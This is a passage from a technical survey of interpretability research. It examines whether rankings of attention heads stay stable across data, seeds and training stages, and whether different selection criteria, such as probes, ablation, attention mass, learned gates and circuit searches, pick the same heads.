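The surviving group did not consist of heads with recognizable linguistic roles. Prasanna and colleagues classified attention patterns and found almost no correlation between a head always surviving and its having a pattern varied enough to reflect relations between words (0.015, or 0.025 when they also accounted for the size of the vectors that the head attends to).

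### Two stages of one training run

Head numbers also remain comparable within a single pretraining run, because each head's weights change gradually. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) used this in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* to test whether they could select heads early in training. To save computation, they looked for heads that attend in much the same way regardless of the text. They measured how much each head's attention weights vary between texts, selected the 25% of heads with the lowest variance, and replaced their attention with a fixed average pattern for the rest of training.

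They selected 36 of the 144 heads in their main model. They ranked the heads a quarter of the way through training and again at the midpoint, in three runs with different pretraining seeds. Within each run, the two sets of 36 shared 30 or 31 heads, and the two rankings of all 144 heads had a Spearman correlation between 0.959 and 0.962.

Two sets of 36 heads chosen uniformly at random would share nine heads on average. Because the selected heads cluster in the early layers, random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected ones would share more, 12.6 to 13.4. Agreement about layers therefore accounts for only about four of the shared heads beyond the nine expected by chance, and agreement about particular heads accounts for another 17 or 18.

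However, the ranking had not fully settled. In a separate comparison, its correlation with the ranking in the fully trained models was 0.87 to 0.90 a quarter of the way through training and 0.95 to 0.97 at the midpoint.

The choice of heads also affected performance. Fixing the attention of random heads, with the same number in each layer, raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) nearly twice as much as fixing the selected heads. When the researchers gave each method the same training time, perplexity rose by 1.24% with random heads and 0.46% with selected ones.

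Across the three pretraining seeds, they compared only how the selected heads were distributed over layers, because heads with the same number may have different functions in different models. The distribution was similar in all three models, with 21 to 24 of the 36 selected heads in the first four layers, compared with an average of 12 for a uniform draw.

These results are the most encouraging in this group, but they rely on attention variance, which needs no labels or fitted classifier and averages over millions of attention weights in each text. Probe accuracy on a few hundred questions is likely to be much noisier. The high overlap also comes from two stages of the same run, so it can't show whether a new run would develop the same heads.

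### Matching heads between training runs

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested whether similar heads develop in separate pretraining runs. They trained small language models in 26 configurations, with 2 to 12 layers and 7 million to 124 million parameters. They trained each configuration from 50 random starts, except the 12-layer models, which had five.

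They match heads by their attention. Every run processes the same 100 prompts, so a head's attention weights on a prompt form a table with the same rows and columns in every model. For a head $h$ in run $m$, they compute the cosine similarity between its table and that of each head in the same layer of another run $n$, average over the prompts, and keep the best match. Averaging over the other runs gives the head's stability:

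$$S(h) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\; \max_{h'}\; \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \cos\!\big(A_h^{m}(p),\, A_{h'}^{n}(p)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $P$ is the set of prompts, and $A_h^m(p)$ is the attention table of head $h$ in run $m$ on prompt $p$. Because the maximum covers every head in the layer, the order of the heads doesn't matter.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. The drop was larger in models with more layers. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, stability rose only slightly, and the best matches for middle-layer heads were often in neighbouring layers.

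Stability here is a best-match cosine similarity, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads reappear. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads can have a fairly high cosine similarity, and choosing the best of eight candidates raises it further. Heads in the same early or late layer also tend to resemble each other more than middle-layer heads do, so a head in one of these layers can have a good match in another run without having a specific counterpart there. Comparing each head's best match in another run with its best match among the other heads of its own layer would help distinguish a specific counterpart from general similarity.

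The figure also depends on the prompts, and stability fell sharply as Bali and colleagues lengthened them from 5 to 50 tokens. In the 8- and 12-layer models, heads were more stable across training runs with AdamW, a common training algorithm that steadily shrinks the weights, than with the older Adam algorithm, even though the models predicted text almost equally well.

For head selection, the main concern is whether the important heads are stable. Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time, measured the rise in perplexity, and correlated that rise with head stability within each layer. The correlations became more negative in later layers, which would mean that unstable heads matter more there. But the correlations were small and noisy. If each was computed from a single layer's 8 or 16 heads, its standard error would be about 0.26 to 0.38, so the trend is only suggestive.

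Bali and colleagues found that the running state was more stable than the heads that write to it. They used a different similarity measure for the running state, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the result fits the idea that different heads can together perform similar computations.

The study measures whether attention patterns reappear, but not whether the matched heads write similar vectors to the running state or rank equally high. A direct test of ranking stability would rank the heads in each run by the same criterion, match them between runs, and check whether the counterparts of one run's top-K heads are also in the other run's top K.

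### Overlap that comes from the order of the list

Sheng and Fu found high agreement between head rankings, but this agreement depended on how they broke ties. Their main models have eight layers of 128 heads. They scored each head by the number of connections in the extracted circuit that pass through it, and took the ten heads with the highest counts. Many heads had the same count, and the software broke ties by taking the heads that came first in the list.

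Sheng and Fu compared a dense model with one that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. On proofs that both models got right, the top-ten sets of heads had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.666, equivalent to eight shared heads out of ten. When they broke ties at random, without changing the circuits or the scores, the overlap fell to about 0.028, or roughly half a shared head. On proofs that the models got nearly right, the overlap fell from 0.554 to 0.027.

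A comparison with random sets had not revealed the problem. With ties broken by list order, the overlap was 0.666, far above the average of 0.199 for random sets drawn from the heads that appeared in any of the top tens (p < 0.001). The test correctly showed that the two selections were not independent, but the dependence came from the list order.

Two rankings without this problem agreed hardly at all. Sheng and Fu made these comparisons with a different pair of dense and sparse models:

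| How heads were ranked | Top-ten overlap |
|---|---|
| Connection counts, ties broken by list order | 0.666 |
| Connection counts, ties broken at random | 0.028 |
| Estimated effect of the head's weights | 0.00585 |
| Measured effect of ablating the head | 0.00585 |
| Two random sets of ten heads | 0.00534 |

The overlap of 0.00585, an average over nine tasks, is exactly what we would get if the two models shared one head on one task and none on the other eight.

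The two models in each of the table's comparisons have the same training seed but different sparsity (the share of weights that are zero), so the table doesn't show the effect of changing the seed. Sheng and Fu also compared models with equal sparsity but different training seeds, using list order to break ties. The overlap between head sets was 0.53 to 0.56 for dense models and about 0.95 for models with 90% sparsity.

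Those figures are too high to reflect real agreement about heads. If the training runs started from independent random weights, a head's number within its layer is unrelated to its function in another run. Even if all ten selected heads came from the same 128-head layer in both models, the expected overlap by number would be only about 0.04. Most of the reported overlap must therefore come from something other than the heads' functions, most likely list order. List order would also explain why the sparsest models agreed best, if they had more heads with equal counts.

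Connection counts still picked out heads with large ablation effects more often than random selection would. In the dense model, 31 of the 90 selections (ten heads for each of nine tasks) were among the 100 heads with the largest ablation effects on the same task, and in the sparse model 46 were. Random selection would give about nine. The selected heads cluster in a few layers, so the counts may mainly identify layers that matter. A layer-matched control would show whether they also identify particular heads.

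Other properties of a circuit can repeat even when its components don't. Sheng and Fu trained models from three kinds of starting checkpoint and ranked the three kinds by the average size of the resulting circuits. Two runs of the circuit search gave the same order every time. They warn that this doesn't show the search found the same components.

Sheng and Fu recommend that papers state their tie-breaking rule along with the scoring rule and the random baseline. A simple check is to shuffle the list of heads separately for each model before sorting by score, and repeat this several times. If the overlap changes much from one shuffle to the next, it depends on ties as well as on the scores.

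## Whether different criteria pick the same heads

Two criteria can select almost entirely different heads even when one of them gives a stable ranking. When Das ranked Ultravox's heads on two separate sets of recordings, 94 of the top 100 were the same both times. A second score, computed from the same attention weights, shared only 4 of its top 100 heads with the first. Noise in the first ranking can't explain such a small overlap, so the two scores must measure different things.

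### Reading, needing, looking and training

The main criteria measure different things, so their top-K sets can differ without any of them being wrong. A probe finds heads that carry readable information, even if the rest of the model doesn't use it. Ablation finds heads whose removal harms the model's performance, though it can miss a head that has a backup, as *HydraHead* points out. Attention mass measures which tokens a head attends to. A learned gate or scaling factor identifies heads where training an edit helps, though these heads may have contributed little before training.

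Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, separated where a head looks from what it writes. Their task hides a sentence in a long text and asks a question that shares no wording with it, so the model can't find the answer by copying. They score a head by how much it adds to the logit of the correct answer token through each position $j$:

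$$\phi_j = a_j \, u^{\top} W_h v_j$$

As before, $a_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ is the value, and $W_h$ is the head's block of the output projection. The vector $u$ converts the running state into the answer's logit. The score is the sum over the hidden sentence minus the sum over an equal length of other text.

In one illustration, the model must answer "Yuki" after reading a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. One head puts 30% of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki". Another puts 8% there and adds 1.3 to that logit. Ranking by attention score places the first head above the second, and ranking by logit score reverses the order.

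Gema and colleagues tested whether including the output matters by replacing $\phi_j$ with $a_j$ alone and keeping the rest of the score unchanged. They then disabled the top heads under each version, by fixing each head's query at an average value, and measured how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones. In Qwen3-8B, the match score was 0.401 with no heads disabled. Disabling the top 50 heads lowered it to 0.148 with the attention version and to 0.000 with the full version, while disabling random heads left it at 0.358 or above. Across six models, disabling the heads chosen with the full version did more damage in three, about the same in two, and less in one, Gemma-3-27B.

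The full score and activation patching also picked mostly different top heads. Activation patching copies a head's output from one prompt into a run on another and measures the effect. The two top-ten lists shared two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B, far more than the roughly 0.1 expected by chance. Because disabling 50 heads together destroyed the model's performance, Gema and colleagues treat their set as important collectively and do not claim that each head matters alone.

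Even scores meant to measure the same property can select different heads. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 ways to find heads that do almost nothing. Each score flagged about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and the highest Jaccard overlap between any two was 0.58. In one pair with this overlap, both scores measured the size of a head's output, one averaged over all tokens and the other at the last token.

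A common sign that a head is inactive is that it attends mostly to the first token, whose value vector is usually close to zero. But a head can also produce a tiny output by spreading its attention over several tokens with small value vectors, and this can't be detected from attention weights alone. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested scores for inactivity by zeroing the heads each score flagged and measuring accuracy on a broad knowledge benchmark. The score based on the size of a head's output relative to the rest of its layer performed best in 8 of 14 models and was among the best three in 13.

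### Causal effect and stable representation

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared two criteria for selecting heads that handle relations between words, such as antonyms or past tenses. They wrote prompts for seven relations in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. Each prompt gives a few solved examples and then a new word.

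Their causal score uses activation patching. They scramble the examples so that the relation disappears, insert a head's average output from intact prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. Their other score compares a head's outputs on every pair of prompts, without using the model's answers. It is high if prompts with the same relation produce similar outputs regardless of format.

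The table shows how many heads the two top-K sets shared in each model, with the number expected from two random sets of 100.

| Model | K = 5 | K = 20 | K = 50 | K = 100 | Expected at K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2.0 |

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the two criteria select largely different heads. This is clearly true at small K, but the rankings are still related. Under the paper's hypergeometric test, the overlap is significant at the 5% level in all four models at K = 100 and in three of them at K = 50.

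Both criteria favour similar layers, though, and this alone could produce the overlap. If both sets of 100 heads were spread evenly over the same third of the layers, they would share about 29 heads by chance in Llama 3.1 8B and about 38 in Qwen2.5 7B, which are almost exactly the observed numbers. The heads may not be spread this way, but a layer-matched test is needed before the overlap can count as agreement about particular heads.

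Both sets were useful for steering, but in different circumstances. For each set, the researchers summed the heads' average outputs into one vector and added it to the model's running state at a chosen layer. The test prompts mixed examples of one relation with examples of English-to-French translation, and the vector was meant to make the model follow the first relation. The best sets had only one to five heads, so the two kinds of vector shared no heads.

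Vectors from the causal heads worked better when they came from prompts in the same format as the test. Vectors from the other heads had smaller effects but kept working when the format changed. The table shows which token gained the most probability in Llama 3.1 70B for one prompt, where the right answer to "salty" was "sweet".

| Source of the vector | Causal heads | Heads with stable representations |
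|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French questions | "su", a French fragment, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The causal heads carried the format along with the relation, so they would work better than the other set when the format is known in advance and worse when it isn't. But the other set did little when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so it seems to strengthen a relation that the model has already inferred from the prompt.

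Opiełka and colleagues patched between formats in Llama 3.1 70B to check whether the causal score had found format-specific heads only because each patch came from a prompt in the same format. In all six combinations, the top five heads included one to four of the original causal heads and none from the second set. The second set may still be a backup that takes over only when the causal heads fail, which patching heads one at a time would not reveal.

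### Two scores from the same attention weights

Das scored attention heads in audio models in two ways. For each head, Das recorded how much attention went to each of six speakers when the question was about each of them in turn. The mass score is the average attention to the speaker the question was about. The selectivity score divides by the head's total attention to all six speakers before averaging, so it measures the share that goes to the right one.

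In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) introduced the mass score for images and argued against dividing it by a head's total attention to the image. A head that barely attends to the image could still have a perfect selectivity score if the little attention it gives goes to the right place. Das found that this did not happen much in practice. The median head in the selectivity top 100 attended more to the recording than most heads in its model.

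The table compares the two top-100 sets. The last two columns give the share of trials in which steering made the model describe the chosen speaker.

| Model | Shared heads | Spearman, all heads | Steering, mass | Steering, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 69 | 0.36 | 64.7% | 98.3% |
| SALMONN | 37 | 0.21 | 80.7% | 90.7% |
| Ultravox | 4 | −0.10 | 1.7% | 99.0% |

The number of shared heads does not predict how similar the results will be. Qwen2-Audio's two sets share 69 heads, but their steering results differ by 34 points, while SALMONN's share only 37 and differ by 10. The correlation over all heads is also a poor predictor of overlap at the top of the ranking. In Qwen2-Audio it is a modest 0.36, despite the 69 shared heads.

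In Ultravox, steering the mass-ranked heads left a description that matched none of the speakers in 69.7% of trials, compared with 40.0% without steering. To test whether this happened because heads with a lot of attention on the audio are the most damaging to disturb, Das split the selectivity top 100 into halves with high and low audio attention. The low half steered better (85.0% vs. 64.7%), but the halves also differed in depth. When Das matched them on depth, the rates were nearly equal, at 68.7% and 67.7%.

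Depth could also explain why the mass-ranked set as a whole failed, since its heads are in much earlier layers than those in the selectivity and random sets. Weighting attention by the size of each head's output raised the mass ranking's success rate from 1.7% to 20.3%, so the ranking's failure to consider output explains at most part of the result.

### Zero and mean ablation

Two researchers can both rank heads by ablation and get different heads, depending on what they put in place of the output. Let $g$ be the gradient of the measurement with respect to a head's output $z$, and $\bar g$ and $\bar z$ their averages over prompts. For small changes, the average effects of the two kinds of ablation are

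$$\text{zero: } \mathbb{E}[g \cdot z], \qquad \text{mean: } \mathbb{E}[g \cdot (z-\bar z)] = \mathbb{E}[g \cdot z] - \bar g \cdot \bar z$$

Zeroing removes a head's entire output, while mean ablation removes only the part that varies with the prompt. A head that writes nearly the same vector on every prompt can therefore have a large score with zeroing and a score near zero with mean ablation.

In an informal test on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the top-ranked head depended on whether heads were zeroed or had their output replaced with its average (mean ablation). The test measured the activity of one feature, a direction in the running state that responds to repeated words. Zeroing head 3 cut the feature's activity by 57%, more than zeroing any other head shown, but mean ablation of the same head raised it by 7%. Head 2 had no effect when zeroed but had the largest effect under mean ablation,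 a 14% rise. The methods agreed in another case, where ablating head 6 either way cut a different feature's activity by about 30%. The test covered a single layer and measured feature activity rather than the model's behaviour, so it shows only that the choice of method can matter.

The right method depends on the purpose. Someone who deletes heads to save computation also loses the constant part of their output, unless they add it back elsewhere, so zeroing gives the relevant score. Someone looking for heads that respond to the content of the prompt should replace a head's output with its mean or with its value from another prompt. In both cases, the code has to change the output before the output projection because, as Huang points out, an edit after the projection does not isolate one head.

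### A contest between three criteria

Comparing head lists shows whether criteria agree, but to find out which criterion is better, researchers have to apply the same intervention to the heads each criterion selects. Gandikota and Bau did this in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. The model answers a question about what happens in a six-panel comic strip. The intervention forces the selected heads to attend to one panel, and succeeds if a separate model judges that the answer describes that panel.

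They compared their mass score, which selects what they call gaze heads, with two published criteria. "Image heads" have total attention to the image that is unusually high for their layer. "Localization heads" have high attention to the image that is also concentrated in a small area. They computed all three scores on the same 500 strips and ran the test on 500 different strips, with each panel as the target in turn, for a total of 3,000 trials. Guessing would succeed in 16.7% of trials.

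| Heads steered | Gaze | Image | Localization | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3% | 10.0% | 24.3% | 9.8% |
| 50 | 63.2% | 36.2% | 41.7% | 15.7% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 69.0% | 60.2% | 14.6% |
| 150 | 75.6% | 60.8% | 59.5% | 13.8% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 58.2% | 58.8% | 13.5% |

Every criterion was tested with the same data, edit and judge, so the differences between the first three columns come from the choice of heads. Testing several values of K was also important, because the order of the criteria changed with K. With 10 heads, image heads did no better than random ones, while localization heads did much better. With 100 heads, image heads beat localization heads by 9 points.

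The contest also shows that two criteria can give similar results while picking different heads. With 200 heads, the image and localization criteria scored within a point of each other, but their top-100 sets shared only 33 heads and their top tens shared none. Logit attribution and a gradient score also gave similar steering results in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, which leaves open whether they picked the same heads. Two criteria with equal results are interchangeable if only the result matters, but a localization claim requires them to agree on the heads.

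The comparison with random heads is less reliable than the comparison between criteria. The random heads came from layers 20 to 35, while most gaze heads are in layers 20 to 28, so the random sets were probably deeper on average. When Gandikota and Bau instead drew random heads from the half of the model's heads with the lowest gaze scores, the random heads' success rate rose from 14.6% to 38.6%. Gaze heads were still far ahead, but the size of their lead depends on which heads the random sets are drawn from. Kadir and Sonntag tested other attention rankings in the same model at the same strength and found that no selected set beat all of its layer-matched random sets.

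The rival criteria were also at a disadvantage because they were designed for other uses. Image heads are used to reduce invented details in a model's descriptions, and localization heads are used to find where an object is in the picture. Neither task requires a head to shift its attention when the question changes, but the gaze score is higher for heads that do, and the intervention relies on that shift.

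### Should the criterion match the intervention?

*Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Lai, Fraser and Titov, 2025) criticizes LoFiT for selecting heads by their scaling factors but then training additive offsets, because a head that benefits from rescaling may not be the best place to add a vector. LoFiT also fixes its choice of heads before it trains the offsets, so it can't drop a head that turns out to be unhelpful.

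Their own method, JoLA, chooses the heads while it trains the edit. Each head has a scaling vector $m_h$, an offset $b_h$, and a separate gate between 0 and 1 for each:

$$z_h' = (1 + g^{m}_h\, m_h) \odot z_h + g^{b}_h\, b_h$$

If both gates are 0, the head's output does not change. During training the gates are random, with a probability of being exactly 0 that the method learns for each one. The method minimizes the task loss plus a penalty for gates that are likely to be open:

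$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_h \left[P(g^{m}_h \neq 0) + P(g^{b}_h \neq 0)\right]$$

A gate therefore tends to stay open only if its edit lowers the task loss by more than the penalty for keeping it open, which $\lambda$ sets. All the gates start open, and most of the selection consists of closing those that don't meet this condition. After training, JoLA ignores heads whose gates have a very low average value and fixes the other gates at their averages. JoLA thus selects heads by the usefulness of the same edits that the model will receive.

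Lai and colleagues trained JoLA and LoFiT on 200 examples per task. On commonsense reasoning and a broad knowledge test, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, JoLA's average accuracy was 8 to 19 points higher than LoFiT's. But LoFiT did worse than the unedited model in two of these four comparisons, scoring 27.8% against 40.0% in one. This suggests that LoFiT trained poorly on so few examples, which could have lowered its accuracy whichever heads it edited. The methods also differ in their final edits, since JoLA can use scaling as well as offsets.

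Other experiments in the paper support parts of the design. JoLA did better with its gates than without them, and better with separate gates for scaling and offsets than with a shared one. It also beat three selection methods from pruning research. These results suggest that selection helps and that some heads suit one kind of edit more than the other. But no experiment compares the same edit trained at heads chosen by a matched criterion and at heads chosen by a mismatched one, so the results don't directly test the argument against LoFiT.

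Yin and colleagues' comparison of five ways to choose heads is a closer test, and its results suggest instead that a criterion can match the form of the intervention and still fail to measure where the intervention works. Ranking heads by the size of their trained offsets matches LoFiT's additive edit, but on average it did worse than ranking them by scaling factors, which don't match the edit, and barely better than choosing heads at random. Offset size may be a bad measure of usefulness, because a head whose output has little influence may need a large offset to have any effect. JoLA's gates avoid this problem by taking into account each edit's effect on the loss.

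A fair test would train JoLA's offset gates and scaling gates separately, and for each kind select the K heads whose gates are most open. It would then train new offsets and new scaling factors at both sets of heads. If it matters that the gates match the kind of edit, each kind of edit should work better at the heads selected with its own gates. Training both kinds at random sets of K heads would show whether either selection was better than chance.

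### When agreement is evidence

Two criteria can share many heads without confirming each other. If researchers compute both scores from the same prompts, an unusual sample can push the same heads up both rankings. Adding this to the earlier formula for two noisy rankings gives

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_A R_B} + \rho_{\text{error}}\sqrt{(1-R_A)(1-R_B)}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the reliabilities of the two scores and $\rho_{\text{error}}$ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose both reliabilities are 0.5 and the true scores are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.3, which in a model with 1,024 heads would look highly significant. Probe accuracy and the length of ITI's vector, for example, come from the same recorded outputs and would share much of their error.

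Researchers can remove this source of agreement by computing each score on a different half of the prompts. This won't help if all the prompts use the same template, because both criteria may then favour heads that respond to its fixed wording. Using a different template for each score avoids that problem, but the scores may then disagree because the wording differs. To measure how much of the disagreement comes from the wording, researchers should also compare each criterion with itself across the two templates.

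Two rankings made from separate data can still overlap because both favor the same layers. When Das ranked heads on the audio task and on a written version of it, the two top-100 sets shared 66 to 74 heads in the three models. Uniform random sets would share 6 to 10, and random sets with the same number of heads in each layer would share 20 to 25. The observed overlap is well above both levels, so the rankings agree on particular heads, not just on layers. In the gaze-head study, pairs of criteria share 26 to 43 heads. This overlap is harder to judge because the paper compares it only with the 8.7 expected from uniform random sets. Two random sets of 100 heads spread evenly over layers 20 to 28 would share about 35.

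Scores can also agree because their formulas share a factor. Logit attribution and gradient-based scores both multiply the head's output by another quantity, so a head with a large output tends to rank high on both. Agreement between an ablation score and an attention score would be more informative, because the ablation score measures an effect on the model's answers and the attention score is computed without them.

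In the gaze-head study, only 13 heads were in the top 100 on all three criteria. To test whether agreement between criteria picks out better heads than the gaze score alone, one could steer these 13 and compare the effect with that of steering many random sets of 13 drawn from the other gaze heads in the same layers.

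## Whether an unstable ranking can still be useful

A criterion can select good heads even if it selects different ones each time, and selecting the same heads every time doesn't guarantee that it does better than a random draw. A criterion can therefore be stable or unstable, and better than random or not, which gives four possible results that each support different claims.

| Ranking | Beats random heads | No better than random heads |
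|---|---|---|
| Stable | The criterion is worth using, and its heads are candidates for a localization claim | The score measures a lasting property of the model, but one that doesn't help this intervention |
| Unstable | The criterion is worth using, but the heads from any one run are not special | The ranking supports neither a practical claim nor a localization claim |

### An invented example

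Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, of which 100 are equally useful for some intervention and the other 900 are useless. A criterion gives its top scores only to useful heads, but noise determines which 16 of the 100 rank highest.

Every run of this criterion selects 16 useful heads, while a random set of 16 contains 1.6 on average. Two runs share only 16²/100, or about 2.6 heads on average, which is a Jaccard overlap of about 0.09. This low overlap doesn't mean the ranking is noise, because the useful heads are interchangeable and the criterion can pick different ones each time.

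A low overlap can still be informative. Two random sets of 16 from the whole model would share only 0.26 heads, a tenth as many. If each run draws K heads at random from a hidden pool of M, the average overlap $\bar r$ gives an estimate of the pool's size:

$$M \approx \frac{K^2}{\bar r}$$

Averaging over many pairs of runs gives a better estimate than using a single pair. Researchers can also count how many different heads the criterion selects over repeated runs. After 20 runs, the criterion in the example would have selected about 97 different heads, and further runs would add few new ones. Twenty random draws from the whole model would have selected about 276. This shows that the criterion draws from a limited pool, but the comparison with random heads is still needed to test whether that pool is useful.

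The value of having 16 useful heads instead of 1.6 depends on the intervention. If every useful head adds to the effect, the selected set has a large advantage. If one useful head is enough, a random set of 16 succeeds about 82% of the time, so selection adds much less. One head was enough for some of the single heads that Wang and Veitch drew at random.

A ranking can also be stable without being useful. Ranking heads by layer number, with ties broken by head number, gives the same order for every sample, template and seed, but it uses no information about the task and may do no better than a random choice. It might beat uniform random sets if the top-ranked layer happens to suit the intervention, but it has no systematic advantage over layer-matched sets because its choice within the layer is arbitrary.

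### Measured cases

Real results rarely fit neatly into one cell of the table. Li and Subramani zeroed the components that recurred on at least half of a task's prompts, then measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen other components, with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. On a Boolean logic task, the selection was stable, with the same components recurring often across prompts, but removing them reduced accuracy little more than removing the random ones.

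The highest-scoring MLP neurons differed greatly from prompt to prompt. A task's neuron circuit contained only the few that recurred on half of the prompts, and removing this circuit usually did far more harm than removing random neurons. The result shows that an unstable selection can contain a small stable part that matters, but it does not show that the changing part matters.

A selection that is stable and beats random components may still have little to do with the task, so those two results aren't enough to support a localization claim. Li and Subramani removed circuits of heads and MLP blocks found with EAP-IG. On average, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did. The circuits contained mostly MLP blocks, so the figure may not hold for heads alone.

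*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) reports a clearer case of an unstable selection that works, though again with circuit edges. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, after which the model should predict the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands in the training text, or from a mixture of them, and generated three datasets for each of these five conditions. On every dataset they ran ACDC, a search that tests edges one at a time and removes an edge if doing so hardly changes the model's output. Across five Pythia models, this gave 75 circuits.

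The average Jaccard overlap of circuits from different datasets in the same band ranged from 0.385 in the largest model to 0.795 in the smallest. Every circuit still outperformed all 100 of its random edge sets of equal size. That baseline is easy to beat because random edges often fail to form a path from the model's input to its output.

A further test examined edges that appeared in the circuits for only one frequency band. These edges were unstable, with only 1% to 2% recurring in all three of that band's circuits. Adding them to a core common to all bands raised accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, and helped almost as much on the other bands. Equal numbers of random edges added only 1% to 3%. Without the core, the unstable edges had no effect. Their value depended on what else was in the circuit, which a score for single heads or edges can miss.

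The pruned BERT models come closest to the fourth combination, because the surviving heads varied with the seed and random subnetworks mostly performed as well as the pruned ones.

### Many circuits for one task

Researchers can also set out to find rival circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for edges in GPT-2 small. They started with DiscoGP, a method that gives every edge a trainable gate and learns which edges to keep. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

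$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{size}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{rest}} + \lambda_o \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

The first three terms favour a circuit that performs the task, has few edges, and leaves a remainder that can't perform the task. In the last term, $E$ is the set of all edges, $R$ contains the edges already used, and $\sigma(l_e)$ measures how far the gate of edge $e$ is open. To test a circuit, they set everything that flows along the edges outside it to zero.

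On the names task, where the model must choose between two people, this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. Across nine tasks, such pairs overlapped by 4.1% to 11.0%, with accuracies from 91% to 100%. Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance, but the two names-task circuits shared about twice as many edges as the roughly 46 expected by chance.

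Circuits also changed without the penalty. The table gives results for the names task with several search methods.

| Search method | What varied | Overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP with the penalty | Search run | 4.1% between two circuits | 100% |
| DiscoGP without the penalty | Random start | 18.5% between two circuits | 100% |
| ACDC | Order of heads within each layer | 174 of 608 edges common to all runs | 91% on average |
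| Edge Pruning, trained on the task alone | Random start | At least 6.4% between any two circuits | 99% on average |
| Edge Pruning, trained to match the model's full output | Random start | At least 34.0% between any two circuits | 97% on average |

ACDC usually examines a layer's heads in numerical order, which is arbitrary. Changing the order changed the circuit, although about half of a typical circuit's 353 edges appeared in every run. EAP, a simpler, deterministic relative of EAP-IG, gave different circuits when the researchers changed only the names in the prompts. These circuits overlapped less as the researchers kept more edges. But EAP's circuits performed relatively poorly, so they are weak evidence that several good circuits exist.

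Edge Pruning also learns gates for edges. Its circuits agreed with each other much more when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word than when they only had to give one name a higher probability than another. Apparently, many more circuits can meet the second requirement.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has no unique or nearly unique mechanism inside the model. They still regard discovered circuits as meaningful and causally relevant, but see each as one of many possible circuits for the task.

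A counting argument supports this claim, since there are so many possible circuits that two very different ones must have nearly the same effect on the output. But the proof treats each head and each MLP block as one edge, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 small and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. It also allows at least two distinguishable values for each measured output, so its guarantee can't cover more than about 150 outputs, such as one per prompt on 150 prompts. And it assumes that the circuits' outputs stay close to the full model's, which is much of what needs explaining. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

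The best reply comes from the paper's own experiments, which suggest that the different circuits share a small core. In 20 runs on the names task with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Twenty random sets of that size would almost certainly have no edges in common. Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit is also strict, because an edge with a 90% chance of being selected in each run would appear in all 20 only 12% of the time.

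Three of those edges form a path from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output. A circuit with only these three edges had an accuracy of 86.7% at choosing the right name. Removing them from the discovered circuits lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When Chen and colleagues excluded them from the search, it found no circuit with accuracy above 80%.

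They conclude that none of the three edges is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, though removing any two reduced it to about 31%. They also found working circuits without the three edges when they split the prompts by word order and searched on each half separately. But the split makes the task easier, because if the giver's name always comes first in the opening clause, the right answer is always the second name, and a circuit can find it by position without detecting which name is repeated.

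Circuits with different edges may also perform the same computation. Makou and colleagues found that circuits for one frequency band mostly worked on the others, and that swapping internal states between bands gave no reliable evidence of separate mechanisms. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They interpret their circuits as many versions of one mechanism. Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers. However, their circuits differed only because of the data and the search, and nobody has yet run the same tests on circuits that differ because a penalty discouraged overlap.

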